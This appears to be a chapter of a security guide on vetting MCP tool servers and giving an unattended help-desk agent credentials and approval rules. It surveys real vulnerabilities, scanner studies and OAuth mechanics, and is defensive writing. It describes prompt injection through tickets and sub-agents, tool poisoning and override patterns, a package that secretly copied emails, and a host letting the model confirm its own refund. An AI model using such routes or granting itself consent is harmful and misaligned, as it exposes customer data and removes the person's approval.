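Careless code can have the same effect as malicious code if it lets a stranger run programs on the machine. MCP Inspector, which developers use to test tool servers, had such a flaw, CVE-2025-49596 (a CVE number identifies one publicly recorded vulnerability). An administrator might well use MCP Inspector to look at the help-desk server. It accepted messages without verifying them, so a crafted message could make it execute an attacker's code. The NSA lists version 0.14.1 as the fix.

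Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows, can offer those workflows to other agents as MCP tools. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports four flaws that IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, published on 28 October 2026. IBM rated two of them 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and attackers could exploit both without an account.

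*MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes how two Langflow features combined to let anyone who could reach a server run code on it. Automatic login, which was on by default, gave every visitor superuser rights, and superusers can add their own code to a workflow. Langflow's source code included a warning that automatic login was only for development, but it stayed on unless people changed the settings.

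The flaws affected every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and only version 1.13.0 fixes them. That version also turns automatic login off by default. Versions 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 came out on the same day, 22 October, so a company that installed the newest 1.12 release would still have had all four flaws.

On 30 October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed six Langflow flaws in its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, but neither critical flaw was among them. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks on another code-execution flaw that needed no login. A separate IBM bulletin, *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*, describes weak checks on commands, logins and file access. The administrator can look up a product's history in a few minutes, and a record like this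 one is a good reason to keep the product off any network that strangers can reach.

### What the server can reach

Many tools take a web address as an argument and fetch its contents. If the server doesn't check the address, anyone who can influence the agent can make the server send requests to machines inside the company's network that outsiders cannot contact directly. This weakness is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). It is especially serious in cloud data centres, where a machine can often get credentials by sending a request to a standard internal address. A customer could try to exploit it by putting a link in a ticket that the nightly agent reads.

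*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers five cases that independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported. The servers involved belonged to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

The Google case was a flaw in MCP Toolbox for Databases, versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. According to the official US record, NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, the software cleaned up the parameters it received but did not properly restrict redirects. A redirect sends the requester on to another address, so a request could start at an acceptable address and end at an internal one. Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges, and protection against domain names that change where they point between the check and the request.

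JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documentation. One checked the address against an allowlist, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the original's good design was not evidence that the copy was safe.

Mohiuddin had argued in May that the flaw was structural and predicted that teams that shared no code would all produce it. The five fixes support the prediction, but measuring how common the flaw is would also require a count of the servers without it.

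An administrator can limit the damage from this kind of mistake without finding it first. The help-desk server needs to contact the help-desk service and probably nothing else. The NSA recommends sending outgoing connections through a proxy that permits only specific addresses. It also advises denying a server access to files and internal networks it does not need.

### Whether the server demands authentication

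The help-desk server holds a credential for reading tickets. If it accepts calls from anyone, then anyone who finds its address can read the tickets, and the help-desk service will receive only requests from an authorized server.

A security flaw can be harder to spot than a missing login. Google's MCP Toolbox had settings to restrict which websites could connect, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026) records that a fixed header admitting every website had been left in the code by mistake. A malicious web page could use this to reach the database tools through a visitor's browser, even if the server was on the visitor's private network. The flaw affected only SSE, a connection method from the protocol's 2024 version, so users of the current method were not exposed.

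Local servers can avoid most of this by communicating over stdio, which Model Context Protocol guidance recommends because it limits access to the client that started the server. To check whether a remote server requires a login, the administrator can connect without credentials, request the tool list and then call a harmless tool. Both steps are useful because a server may show its list to everyone but require a login for calls. Accepting calls from anyone is reasonable for a public weather service but not for a server that reads customer tickets.

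The NSA also recommends scanning the company's network for tool servers that accept connections without a login. An employee may have started one for an experiment and left it running.

### What the server depends on

Most programs include libraries written by other people. If a server's package accepts any version of a library, two installations of the same server version can contain different code. An administrator who approved version 1.4.0 of the help-desk package may still get a library released yesterday.

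Trent recommends identifying container images by digest, which also pins the libraries inside them, and keeping a list of each server's components. When a flaw in a library becomes public, the company can then quickly find which machines have it. However, a company that pinned Langflow at 1.12.8 and ignored later security announcements would keep that version's flaws indefinitely, so somebody has to follow the announcements for every approved version.

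An agent also depends on the software that protects it. ToolHive treats every tool server as untrusted and runs each one in an isolated container. But GitLab's *CVE-2026-58196* (2026) describes how ToolHive, while working out how to log in to a remote server, sent requests to addresses that the server chose. ToolHive sent them from its own process, outside the container, and did not block internal addresses.

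### How common the weaknesses are

*Same Name, Different Server* searched for weaknesses in the source code of servers in the official registry, which gives an administrator a better idea than individual cases do of how likely the next server is to have a problem. The study could fetch code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers listed in August 2026. A scanner checked this code against 31 text patterns covering eight classes of weakness. It flagged at least one problem in 2,183 of these servers (15.2%) and at least one high-severity problem in 1,599 (11.1%).

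A text pattern can match a suspicious line but often can't show whether the line is dangerous in context, so the census included a check by hand. One person examined 42 flagged findings from each of the seven classes in which the scanner had found anything (294 in total), plus 120 files in which it had found nothing, giving the study 414 labels. The scanner's precision for each class is the share of the examined findings that turned out to be real.

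Multiplying the flagged rate by the precision gives a corrected rate. For servers open to the network, 30 of the 42 findings were real:

9.57% × 30/42 = 6.83%

For command injection, where outside text can end up in a command that the server executes, only seven were real:

1.06% × 7/42 = 0.18%

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Share of 14,353 | Real findings out of 42 | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
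| Open to the network without authentication | 1,373 | 9.57% | 30 | 6.83% |
| Dependency without a fixed or verified version | 425 | 2.96% | 39 | 2.75% |
| Fetches addresses without checking them | 191 | 1.33% | 30 | 0.95% |
| Command or code injection | 152 | 1.06% | 7 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad permissions | 127 | 0.88% | 10 | 0.21% |
| Poorly protected passwords or keys | 99 | 0.69% | 16 | 0.26% |
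| Passes the caller's token to another service | 98 | 0.68% | 33 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | 0 | 0% | none to check | none |

The correction moves command injection from fourth place to last, because the scanner's pattern matching can find a line that executes a command but can't determine whether outside text ever reaches it. The scanner was nearly always right about unfixed dependencies, which are visible in a single line of a file. In the census, the corrected share of servers with any high-severity weakness is roughly 7.6%, down from 11.1%.

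These estimates are fairly rough. With only 42 findings per class, the true rate for open servers could plausibly be between 5.4% and 7.9%, and a second person might have judged some findings differently. The correction also removes false alarms but doesn't add problems the scanner missed. The manual check of the 120 unflagged files found two real problems, a rate of 1.7% per file. The scanned repositories contained 19 files on average, so the share of servers with a missed problem could be well above that.

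The scanner behind the 6.83% figure looked for settings that accept connections on every network interface, turn authentication off or admit requests from any website. A server with one of these settings may still be behind a company firewall where no stranger can reach it. The settings often come from the templates developers start with, and *Same Name, Different Server* argues that safer defaults in those templates would be the easiest way to reduce the risk.

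### Why zero detections of tool poisoning proves little

*Same Name, Different Server* detected no tool poisoning in 14,353 servers and calculates an upper bound of 0.027% on the share of poisoned servers, or about four servers. This calculation accounts for chance but assumes that the scanner would detect a poisoned tool definition. Nobody could test that assumption on this data because the sample contained no known cases of poisoning.

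The scanner had four patterns for tool poisoning, based on published examples such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. An attacker can express the same intention in many other ways. The scanner could also check only the 4,238 of 13,051 repositories from which it recovered tool definitions. Counting only those repositories raises the upper bound to about 0.09%, which still holds only if the scanner misses nothing.

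The census used code from repositories and did not connect to any server, so it would miss definitions that a remote server's operator sends but that appear nowhere in the public code. `productivity-suite` spread through proposed changes to other projects, a route that a study of registry entries would also miss. The result is still useful evidence that crude, copied attacks were rare in the official registry in August 2026, but it provides little evidence about more careful attackers.

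### Why stars are a weak guide

People who can't read the code often rely on popularity, which GitHub shows as the number of users who have starred a project. *Same Name, Different Server* reports a practically zero correlation (0.008) between a server's stars and the number of problems found.

In a model that also accounted for the amount of code and the age of the project, the odds of a high-severity finding were about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with no stars. But popular servers tend to have more code, and more code means more findings, so an administrator can't count on this advantage when choosing between servers of different sizes. Together, the visible signals in the model, including stars, age, licence and recent maintenance, explained very little about which servers had problems.

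The census also divided servers into ten groups by popularity. The most popular tenth had the lowest rate of high-severity findings, 7.5%, and the second-least popular tenth had the highest, 18.6%. The differences among the lowest four groups probably have nothing to do with popularity, because more than 7,000 servers had no stars, enough to fill all four groups. The paper instead suggests that servers in the second-least popular tenth may be visible enough for people to use but not for anyone to review.

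A very high star count is therefore weak evidence that a package is free of careless mistakes. It is even weaker evidence that the package isn't malicious, because packages collect stars and downloads while they are still harmless, as `postmark-mcp` did.

A server's connection method was more informative. Of the 308 servers that still declared the outdated SSE method, 44.2% had a high-severity finding, compared with 12.3% of servers using the current HTTP method. These are uncorrected scanner results. Old connection code probably doesn't cause most of the problems, but it does suggest that nobody has updated the server for some time.

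### Tests of live servers

Padilla connected to servers on the public internet instead of reading their code. Four rounds of searching in July 2026 found 640 working servers through eleven sources, such as registries, certificate records and internet scanning services. A program called Corvus then tested 414 of them by sending requests and examining the responses.

The study's most prominent finding is that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, the standard method for granting an application limited access to an account. The census's 6.83% figure measures something different, so the gap between the two is not evidence that either study is wrong.

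A server without OAuth can still require a fixed token or an API key. In the only round that recorded whether servers required any credential, 106 of 464 (23%) required none. For ethical reasons, Padilla did not test servers that demanded a login, so the 91.8% comes from a group that was much more likely to have weak authentication.

Even the 23% covers only servers that answered on the public internet, while the census included thousands of packages that people install on their own machines and that never accept outside connections. The census's search patterns also mainly matched lines of code that open a server up, so they may have missed servers whose developers never wrote a login.

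The studies also disagree about tool poisoning. Corvus flagged 47 of the 414 servers for it, while the census found none. But Corvus used a broader definition that included any server whose tool list changed during the test without a notification, and some of those changes may have been ordinary updates. Padilla has not yet measured the precision of Corvus's tests, so Corvus's counts by class are comparable to the census's uncorrected figures.

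The strongest result is the 68 vulnerabilities that Padilla confirmed by hand and reported to the developers. In one, a document-processing server's tool fetched any address it received, and its response times indicated that it could reach the internal address that provides cloud credentials. The fix was an allowlist of domains. Only a live test could show that the server's network allowed the request, although a text pattern might have flagged the relevant line.

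The study also counted 687 tools that appeared to let anyone run commands without a login. It identified them mainly from their names and descriptions, and some may belong to services that intentionally run visitors' code in isolation. The figure is still alarming, but the number of servers involved may be smaller because one server can offer many tools.

Three days after the third round, 193 of its 464 servers (41.6%) were unreachable. Many were presumably experiments or temporary deployments. For an agent that runs every night, a server with no record of staying online is a poor choice even if it has no security flaws.

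### Using scanners in the decision

It makes sense to begin with a scan, which is quick and catches some common mistakes. Based on the census's precision figures, a report of a dependency without a fixed version or a token passed to another service is probably correct, so the company can block the server until someone has dealt with the problem. Five out of six reports of command injection in the census were false, so a programmer should trace the data through the code before the company rejects a server for that reason. Other scanners will have different error rates, which their makers should be able to supply.

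A clean result means less, because malicious code can look normal. The malicious line in `postmark-mcp` added a hidden recipient to an email, which is normal for an email program. No general pattern could identify the line as theft, because that depends on whose address it was. Koi says its system flagged the package because the package's behaviour changed between versions.

For the help-desk server, the administrator can add a trial on an isolated machine with invented tickets and a test account. The trial should use every tool many times and compare the tool definitions before and after, which would have exposed `productivity-suite`. Corvus compared tool lists after a 30-second wait or a single call, so that comparison alone would not have reached the three-call threshold. The administrator should note which machines the server contacts and also read the messages it sends, because the copied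 emails from `postmark-mcp` presumably left through Postmark's own service. A trial of version 1.0.16 would have revealed the extra recipient, but a trial of 1.0.15 would have found nothing because that version did not yet copy emails.

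## Giving an agent credentials when the user is absent

The help-desk server has passed the administrator's checks, but the nightly agent still has no permission to read the tickets. It needs a credential, such as a key or token, that the host can send with each request. A local server that communicates over stdio takes its credentials from its environment, the settings the host gives it at start-up. Remote servers use a more elaborate system based on OAuth, in which a person normally approves the access.

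Suppose the help-desk vendor also runs a remote server at `https://mcp.example.com`, and the administrator prefers it to the npm package. Maria, who manages the support team, can approve access to the tickets in the afternoon, but not at 2 a.m., when she is asleep.

### How a person authorizes a remote server

OAuth separates the server that holds the data from the server that grants access to it. Here the tool server holds the tickets, while an authorization server checks who Maria is and issues tokens. The vendor may run both, or it may rely on somebody else's authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the process:

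1. The client sends the tool server a request without a token. The tool server refuses it and gives the address of a file that names its authorization server. The refusal should also list the scopes the client needs, meaning the sets of actions that a token can permit.
2. The client fetches that file, and then the authorization server's description of its own addresses and features.
3. The client identifies itself with a client ID.
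4. The client opens the authorization server's page in Maria's browser. The request contains the scopes, the tool server's address and a hash of a random secret that the client has just generated.
5. Maria logs in and approves. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a code.
6. The client sends the code, the original secret and the tool server's address to the authorization server, and receives an access token. Someone who had intercepted only the code could not do this without the secret.
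7. The client includes the access token in every request. Each time, the tool server checks that the token is valid and unexpired, that it is meant for this server, and that its scopes cover the call.

Some access tokens are random strings that the tool server has to look up. Others are signed records that it can read directly. Maria's might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
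  "sub": "maria",
  "aud": "https://mcp.example.com",
  "scope": "tickets:read",
  "exp": 1796140800
}
```

In order, they give the issuer (the authorization server that created the token), the user, the audience (the server that may accept the token), the scope and the expiry time, which here is 16:00 UTC on 1 December 2026.

This token does not let the agent close a ticket. If the agent later tries to, the tool server should name the missing scope in its refusal, and the client can send Maria back to the browser to approve it. This is called step-up authorization. The client should request the new scope along with all its earlier ones, so that it doesn't lose any it still needs. Because the process never removes a scope, an agent's permissions can grow over months.

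An agent's permissions can also be too broad from the start. If a tool server's first refusal lists no scopes, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. Model Context Protocol security guidance therefore calls for servers to publish only a minimal set. If the help-desk server also publishes `tickets:delete`, Maria may approve deletion for an agent that only needs to read.

### What the specification requires

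Authorization is optional in MCP, so a remote server without any login can still conform. The specification only recommends these rules even for servers that do restrict access over HTTP. For those that adopt them, some parts are mandatory:

| | Mandatory | Recommended or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Client | name the tool server in both requests to the authorization server; use the random secret; send the token in a header, never in a web address | request only the scopes it needs; ask for a refresh token |
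| Tool server | publish the address of its authorization server; accept only tokens issued for itself; never pass them on | list the required scopes when it refuses a request |
| Authorization server | follow OAuth 2.1; use encrypted connections; check the client's return address exactly | issue short-lived access tokens; name itself in its response; issue refresh tokens |

MCP acquired these rules gradually. It did not require named audiences until June 2025, according to a table in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026). A server that nobody has updated since its first year may accept tokens that it should now reject. To test for this, the administrator can send the help-desk server a valid token for a different server and confirm that the help-desk server rejects it.

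### Why a token names its audience

The help-desk server and the chat server might both accept tokens from the company's login system. Every night, the agent sends the chat server a token to post the summary. An attacker who has taken over the chat server could forward that token to the help-desk server. If the help-desk server checked only that the token was genuine and unexpired, it would return the tickets. If it also checked the token's audience, meaning the server the token is intended for, it would reject the token.

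*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) calls this failure audience confusion and says it is the most common exploit in production, but gives no figures. To prevent it, the client must name the tool server in the `resource` parameter.

Token passthrough is a related mistake in how a tool server is built. The help-desk server has to query the vendor's ticket database to answer a call, and its developer might have it forward Maria's token to the database. The database's logs could then show Maria's client as the source of a request that the tool server sent. A thief with a stolen token could also extract data from the database through the tool server. The specification forbids passthrough and requires the tool server to use a separate token for the database.

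A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose a tool server connects many different clients to an online calendar, and the calendar company sees them all as one application. Maria approves that application once, and her browser stores a cookie so she won't have to approve it again. If the tool server lets new clients join without asking her about each one, an attacker's client can use her earlier approval to get into her calendar. To prevent this, the tool server must keep its own list of the clients each user has approved. It must also show the user a consent page with the new client's name, scopes and return address before it contacts the calendar company.

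MCP servers now use identifiers in place of sessions. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) warns that a prompt injection could plant or read one of these identifiers. This helps an attacker only if the server doesn't check the caller's permission. A server can do so by storing each identifier with the user from the verified token and refusing it from anyone else. However, if a company runs all its nightly agents under one account, this check cannot stop one run from accessing another's data.

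Token checks cannot detect that a customer's ticket has misled an agent, because the agent makes its harmful calls with the right token for the right server. An agent with overly broad access to GitHub can expose private code this way.

### Fake authorization servers and fake clients

A client that uses many tool servers also deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker gets the client to send the attacker's server a code that an honest authorization server issued. The random secret doesn't prevent this, because the client sends it along with the code. The attacker can then exchange both for a token for Maria's tickets.

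Issuer validation prevents this. The client records which issuer it expects before it opens the browser. When the code arrives, the client compares that record with the issuer named in the response, character by character, and stops if they differ. Dhamsania recommends doing this "ahead of it becoming mandatory", but since July the specification has required clients to make the comparison whenever the response names an issuer. Authorization servers don't yet have to name one. If a server neither indicated that it would send an issuer nor sent one, the client continues without protection. The specification's maintainers expect to close this gap in a future version.

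Clients must also store registered credentials under their issuer's name and never send them to another issuer. If a tool server points to a new authorization server, the client should report an error instead of trying its old credentials there. An unattended run should then stop, even if the support team gets no summary that morning.

Authorization servers have the reverse problem with unknown clients. Under an older method, dynamic registration, a program could register itself and supply its own name, so the consent page might show Maria a familiar product name that an attacker had entered. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends client metadata documents instead. With this method, a client's ID is the web address of a small file on its developer's domain, containing the client's name and permitted return addresses. The authorization server fetches the file, checks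 that the ID inside matches the file's address, and refuses any return address that the file does not list. An attacker can still copy a well-known client's ID but cannot have the authorization code delivered to their own website.

Desktop applications benefit less because their return address is usually `localhost`, the user's own computer. The file proves who owns a domain, but any program on Maria's computer could be listening at that address while the consent page shows the genuine client's name. Authorization servers must therefore display the return address and should add a warning when it is local.

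A metadata document also cannot distinguish one agent from another. It identifies the application, as Dissanayaka points out, so two nightly agents on the same host software could have the same client ID.

Both methods will remain in use for a while. The Model Context Protocol deprecation policy keeps dynamic registration for at least twelve months from July 2026. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), which describes the replacement, is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind the OAuth standards. A new version of the draft was also released in July 2026.

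### What goes wrong at 2 a.m.

MCP's maintainers acknowledge that this system does not suit unattended agents. Their August 2026 roadmap described authorization as "built around a person approving access in a browser", and the version updated on 16 November says it "assumes a person with a browser at consent time" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The updated version adds that callers are increasingly cloud programs with their own identity, agents acting for an absent user, or agents that start others and should give them less authority.

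When an unattended agent needs a new permission, there is no browser in which the user can approve it. If Maria approved only reading and the agent tries to tag a ticket at 2:10, the client should ask her for another scope but can't, so the call fails. This is safe, but after a few nights of failed calls the administrator may be tempted to get every scope approved in advance.

The host can keep a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens, so that Maria doesn't have to log in every day. In an example from WorkOS, a company that sells login software, the access token lasts an hour and the refresh token lasts far longer. Maria's one approval in December may therefore cover calls the agent makes in March for purposes she never considered.

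Many people skip OAuth and paste an API key, a fixed string that identifies an account, into the configuration. In their roadmap, the maintainers say that existing servers rely on such keys and on long-lived refresh tokens, but they give no figures. An API key may never expire and may carry all of its owner's permissions. Configuration files also often end up in public, as Li and Gao found with the working GitHub tokens on mcp.so. According to Dhamsania, the security organization OWASP ranks token mismanagement and exposed secrets first in its list of ten MCP risks, partly because a prompt injection can often extract secrets stored in a model's memory.

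The problem grows when an agent starts sub-agents, which each do part of its work. Suppose the nightly agent starts one to translate foreign-language tickets and gives it a copy of its own environment. The translator can now look up customer records and post to the chat channel, although it needs neither. An attacker who plants a prompt injection in a Portuguese ticket can therefore misuse the same access as one whose injection reaches the main agent.

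### Letting the agent act for Maria

A stored refresh token is the simplest option because it needs only one session in Maria's browser and somewhere safe to keep the token. The client can request a refresh token, but the authorization server decides whether to issue it. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the July version's guidance on refresh tokens as a clarification for long-running agents, since OAuth has included them for years.

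Model Context Protocol security rules require authorization servers to replace a public client's refresh token at each use. Public clients are applications that cannot keep a secret. If a thief uses the token first, the agent's copy stops working, and the failed run may reveal the theft. But a crash after the exchange and before the host saves the new token would also leave the agent with a token that no longer works, and Maria would have to log in again.

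The agent's access also depends on Maria's account. If she leaves and the company closes her account, the nightly summaries may stop. If nobody revokes the token, the agent may keep reading tickets with her permissions after she has left.

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* gives that decision to the employer. It uses the company's identity provider, the system through which employees log in to their work applications, such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra ID. Administrators set there which employees may use which tool servers. The official Python library's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, describes how a client gets a token this way:

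1. Maria logs in to the identity provider, which gives the client a signed record of her login.
2. The client sends that record back to the identity provider and asks for access to the help-desk server.
3. If company policy allows it, the identity provider returns a signed grant that names Maria, the client, the tool server and the scopes.
4. The client presents the grant to the help-desk server's authorization server, along with a client secret that somebody registered in advance, and receives an ordinary access token.

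In the documentation's example, the grant expires after five minutes and works only once. The authorization server issues no refresh token, so when the access token expires, the client needs a new grant, which the identity provider can refuse. According to the extension's documentation, revoking an employee's access takes effect immediately. However, a tool server could still accept a token issued just before the revocation. This gap is short in the example because access tokens also last five minutes, but it would be much longer for a service with day-long tokens.

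The extension became stable on 18 June 2026. Carleton's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among the extension's adopters. Anthropic made it generally available for Claude's business plans on 24 August, according to WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA* (2026). Once an administrator enables it, users don't see a consent page for each server, according to Anthropic's documentation.

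This extension makes things easier for employees but only partly solves the problem of the nightly agent. The process still starts with Maria's login, and the record of that login eventually expires. A 2 a.m. run works only if the host still holds a login record that the identity provider will accept. Model Context Protocol guidance on choosing between extensions recommends this one for employees at work and a different one for background services.

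### Letting the agent act as itself

The nightly agent summarises tickets for a whole team, so there is no strong reason for it to log in as Maria. OAuth's client credentials method lets a program log in as itself. McAdams (2025), in *Support OAuth client credentials flow in authorization*, points out that the original authorization specification mentioned this method but later versions dropped it, which left MCP with no way to handle cases where no user was available.

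Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* restores the client credentials grant as an official extension, intended for work that runs on a schedule or in response to events. For example, a company might register its agent with the authorization server in advance. When the agent runs at 2 a.m., the client proves its identity, requests access to the help-desk server and receives an access token without opening a browser.

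The client can prove its identity with a secret, which works much like a password, or by signing a short statement with a private key. The documentation recommends signing because the key never leaves the client and a captured statement soon expires (after five minutes in the documentation's example). A thief who copies the key could still impersonate the agent until the company replaces the key.

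An agent with its own identity is also easier to manage. The help desk's logs can show which calls came from the agent, and the company can switch it off without locking Maria out. But the vendor has to decide which tickets the agent may see, because the token no longer represents a person whose existing permissions the vendor could apply.

Workload identity removes the stored secret as well. Cloud platforms can already give a workload, meaning a running program, a short-lived signed token that identifies it. A service that trusts the platform can accept the token as proof of identity. IETF's draft *Workload Identity* (2026) describes the aim as getting credentials without managing secrets directly. In Google Cloud's *Authenticate with access tokens through Workload Identity Federation*, a program running outside Google Cloud sends its token to a Google service, which verifies it and returns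 a short-lived token for Google Cloud, so the program needs no permanent key.

MCP has no standard way yet to give an agent credentials when the user is absent. The maintainers' roadmap lists a proposal, SEP-1933, as planned work. Some vendors have gone ahead without a standard. MintMCP's *Workload identity federation* describes a service that accepts platform tokens from agents, available only to customers who request it. Workload identity leaves no permanent key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the machine could keep requesting new tokens while they control it.

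### Making a stolen token less useful

The nightly agent's translator only needs to read tickets. With token exchange, an existing OAuth standard, the main agent can send its token to an authorization server and receive a narrower one for the translator. The new token might permit only `tickets:read` and expire after ten minutes. Enterprise-Managed Authorization already uses token exchange to turn Maria's login record into a grant. The roadmap includes an agreed way for agents to use token exchange for delegation, but that work is unfinished.

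A narrower token helps only if the translator cannot reach the main agent's original token. If both agents run in one process and read the same environment variables, a misled translator might find that token there. A scope such as `tickets:read` may also cover every ticket in the system, because a scope limits the kinds of action an agent can take but not necessarily the records it can access.

Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it, but a proof-of-possession token works only for a client that also has a particular private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) defines the standard that MCP plans to use. WorkOS explains that a DPoP client signs a new proof for every request, so a token that leaks into a log file is useless without the key. The social network Bluesky already requires DPoP for all authorized requests.

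DPoP can strengthen the other methods but doesn't replace them, because the agent still has to get a token. If the host stores the key in the same folder as the token, a thief who copies the folder gets both. An attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need to steal either one, since the agent will sign the request itself.

Whichever method produces it, a stolen access token without proof of possession works at its one server, within its scopes, until it expires. The methods differ more in what happens when someone steals the credential behind it:

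| Method | What it needs | What a thief could do | Status in MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted API key | an account that can create keys | everything the key permits, until somebody replaces it | outside the authorization rules |
| Stored refresh token | one browser approval and safe storage | get new access tokens until it expires or somebody revokes it | in the core specification, optional |
| Client credentials | advance registration and a secret or private key | log in as the agent until the company replaces the secret or key | official extension, optional |
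| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | an identity provider, a user's login and a registered client | nothing with the grant alone, which also requires the client's secret | stable extension, optional |
| Workload identity | a platform that issues identities and a server that trusts it | act as the agent until the platform's token expires | proposed |
| Token exchange | an authorization server that can issue narrower tokens | only what the narrower token permits, until it expires | standard exists; use for delegation in MCP planned |
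| DPoP | a private key and support on both sides | nothing with the token alone | standard exists; MCP's version planned |

### Credentials for the three servers

The next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027, pushed back from December 2026. The roadmap also describes its contents as current thinking, not firm commitments, so a company that wants its agent running this winter has to use what exists now.

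For the help desk, client credentials with a signed statement would be the best choice, with `tickets:read` as the only scope. Both the host and the vendor must support the extension, which is never on by default. If the vendor offers only the browser method, the administrator can create a separate help-desk account that can only read tickets, and approve the agent's access from that account. The refresh token then carries that account's limited access instead of Maria's. If the vendor offers only API keys, a separate read-only key in a secrets manager (a service that stores credentials and controls which programs can get them) is much safer than a copy of Maria's key in the configuration file.

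The company runs the customer-records server itself, so it could configure the server to trust its cloud platform's tokens today without waiting for SEP-1933, though it might have to change the arrangement when MCP settles on a standard. The chat server needs a credential that can post to only one channel. If the chat service doesn't offer a scope that narrow, the administrator will have to enforce the limit in the host or in the tool server.

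### Proof that a person is present

All these credentials specify what an agent may do, but not whether a user is present. WorkOS treats permission and presence separately. Someone who logged in eight hours ago still has the same permissions, but is much less likely to be at the keyboard. If a server refuses a call because it requires a user to be present, the right response is a new login. If the agent requested more scopes instead, it would gain authority because the user was absent.

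The roadmap mentions "human-presence attestation", which would let servers distinguish interactive clients from agents running alone. The idea is still under discussion and has no agreed design, and the working group on agent identity may not take it up. With such a signal, the help-desk server could let the nightly agent read tickets but accept deletions only when a person had just confirmed they were present.

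The difficult part would be getting evidence of the user's presence that an agent could not produce itself. A host's statement that a user is present is only as reliable as the host. A click in a browser proves little because agents can operate browsers, so convincing evidence would probably require something physical, such as a fingerprint or a security key. Even that would not show that the user had read what they were approving.

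## Deciding which tool calls run without approval

The nightly agent can now log in to its three servers and post its summary. Suppose Maria's team also wants it to close duplicate tickets and pay small refunds. The administrator could give its credentials those permissions, but permission to close tickets would also let the agent close tickets that aren't duplicates. During the day, the host can show Maria each call and wait for her to approve it. At night she isn't there to do that, so the calls need another check.

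### How work starts and continues with nobody present

The company's agent starts on a 2 a.m. timer that customers cannot change. It could instead start on an event, such as a ticket arriving, or when another program calls it. The choice affects who controls the agent. If every ticket starts a run, anyone who can send a ticket can start the agent as often as they like, with any text they choose.

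Consumer agents now run in the background too. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on personal agents. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, says each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working after the user leaves. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reports that Dots review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, but this background research is read-only.

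Sensitive actions require the user's approval. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's example of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His Dot noticed, prepared the invoice and "sent it after his approval". On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Subscribers in the US also got Wallet, which completes purchases once the user approves them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Users can also set custom rules for what a Dot may do on its own, and *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) lists a separate check before a Dot acts.

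This arrangement works for an invoice, which can wait a few hours, but less well for the nightly agent, because the team wants the duplicates gone by morning.

Some tool calls also outlast the agent's attention. Exporting a year of tickets might take 40 minutes, which is too long for a client to hold a connection open. The Tasks extension, which Model Context Protocol moved out of the core specification in July 2026, lets a server reply immediately and finish later. Agentic AI Foundation documentation describes the exchange:

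1. The client calls a tool, and the server returns a task ID and the length of time it will keep the task.
2. The client requests the task's status at intervals with `tasks/get`. The status is `working`, `input_required`, `completed`, `failed` or `cancelled`.
3. If the server needs more information, it changes the status to `input_required` and includes its question. The client replies with `tasks/update` and goes back to checking.
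4. When the task is complete, the server includes the result in its last status reply.

Model Context Protocol documentation advises clients to store task IDs so that they can resume checking a task's status after a crash. A task can therefore keep running after the agent run that started it has ended. An administrator who stops an agent should also cancel its tasks, because an export, for example, may otherwise continue on the vendor's machine.

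### Questions nobody can answer

A server can also return `input_required` to an ordinary call, without creating a task. In the Model Context Protocol specification's example, a tool requests the user's GitHub name, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The help-desk server might use this to request confirmation before refunding a customer who has already had a refund this month, but Maria is asleep and can't answer.

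According to the extension's documentation, clients are to present such requests "to the user or model". If the host passes this one to the model, the agent confirms its own refund, and the help-desk server may record the confirmation as if a person had given it. A model can reasonably supply a missing fact, such as an order number it has already read, but it should not supply consent. Requests for facts and requests for consent can arrive in the same format, so the administrator may have to write a rule for each tool. The answers also go to the server's operator, so a malicious server could use its questions to collect customer data.

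The safer default is for the host to leave the question unanswered, record it and move on to the next ticket. This works only if the server keeps the task until morning. The administrator should find out how long the vendor's server keeps tasks, and test that no money moves before the server receives an answer.

### What the specification asks of a person

The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it also states that the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". The protocol could hardly enforce human approval, because a server receives a call with a name and arguments, and nothing in that message proves that a person saw it. The NSA quotes the project's admission that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

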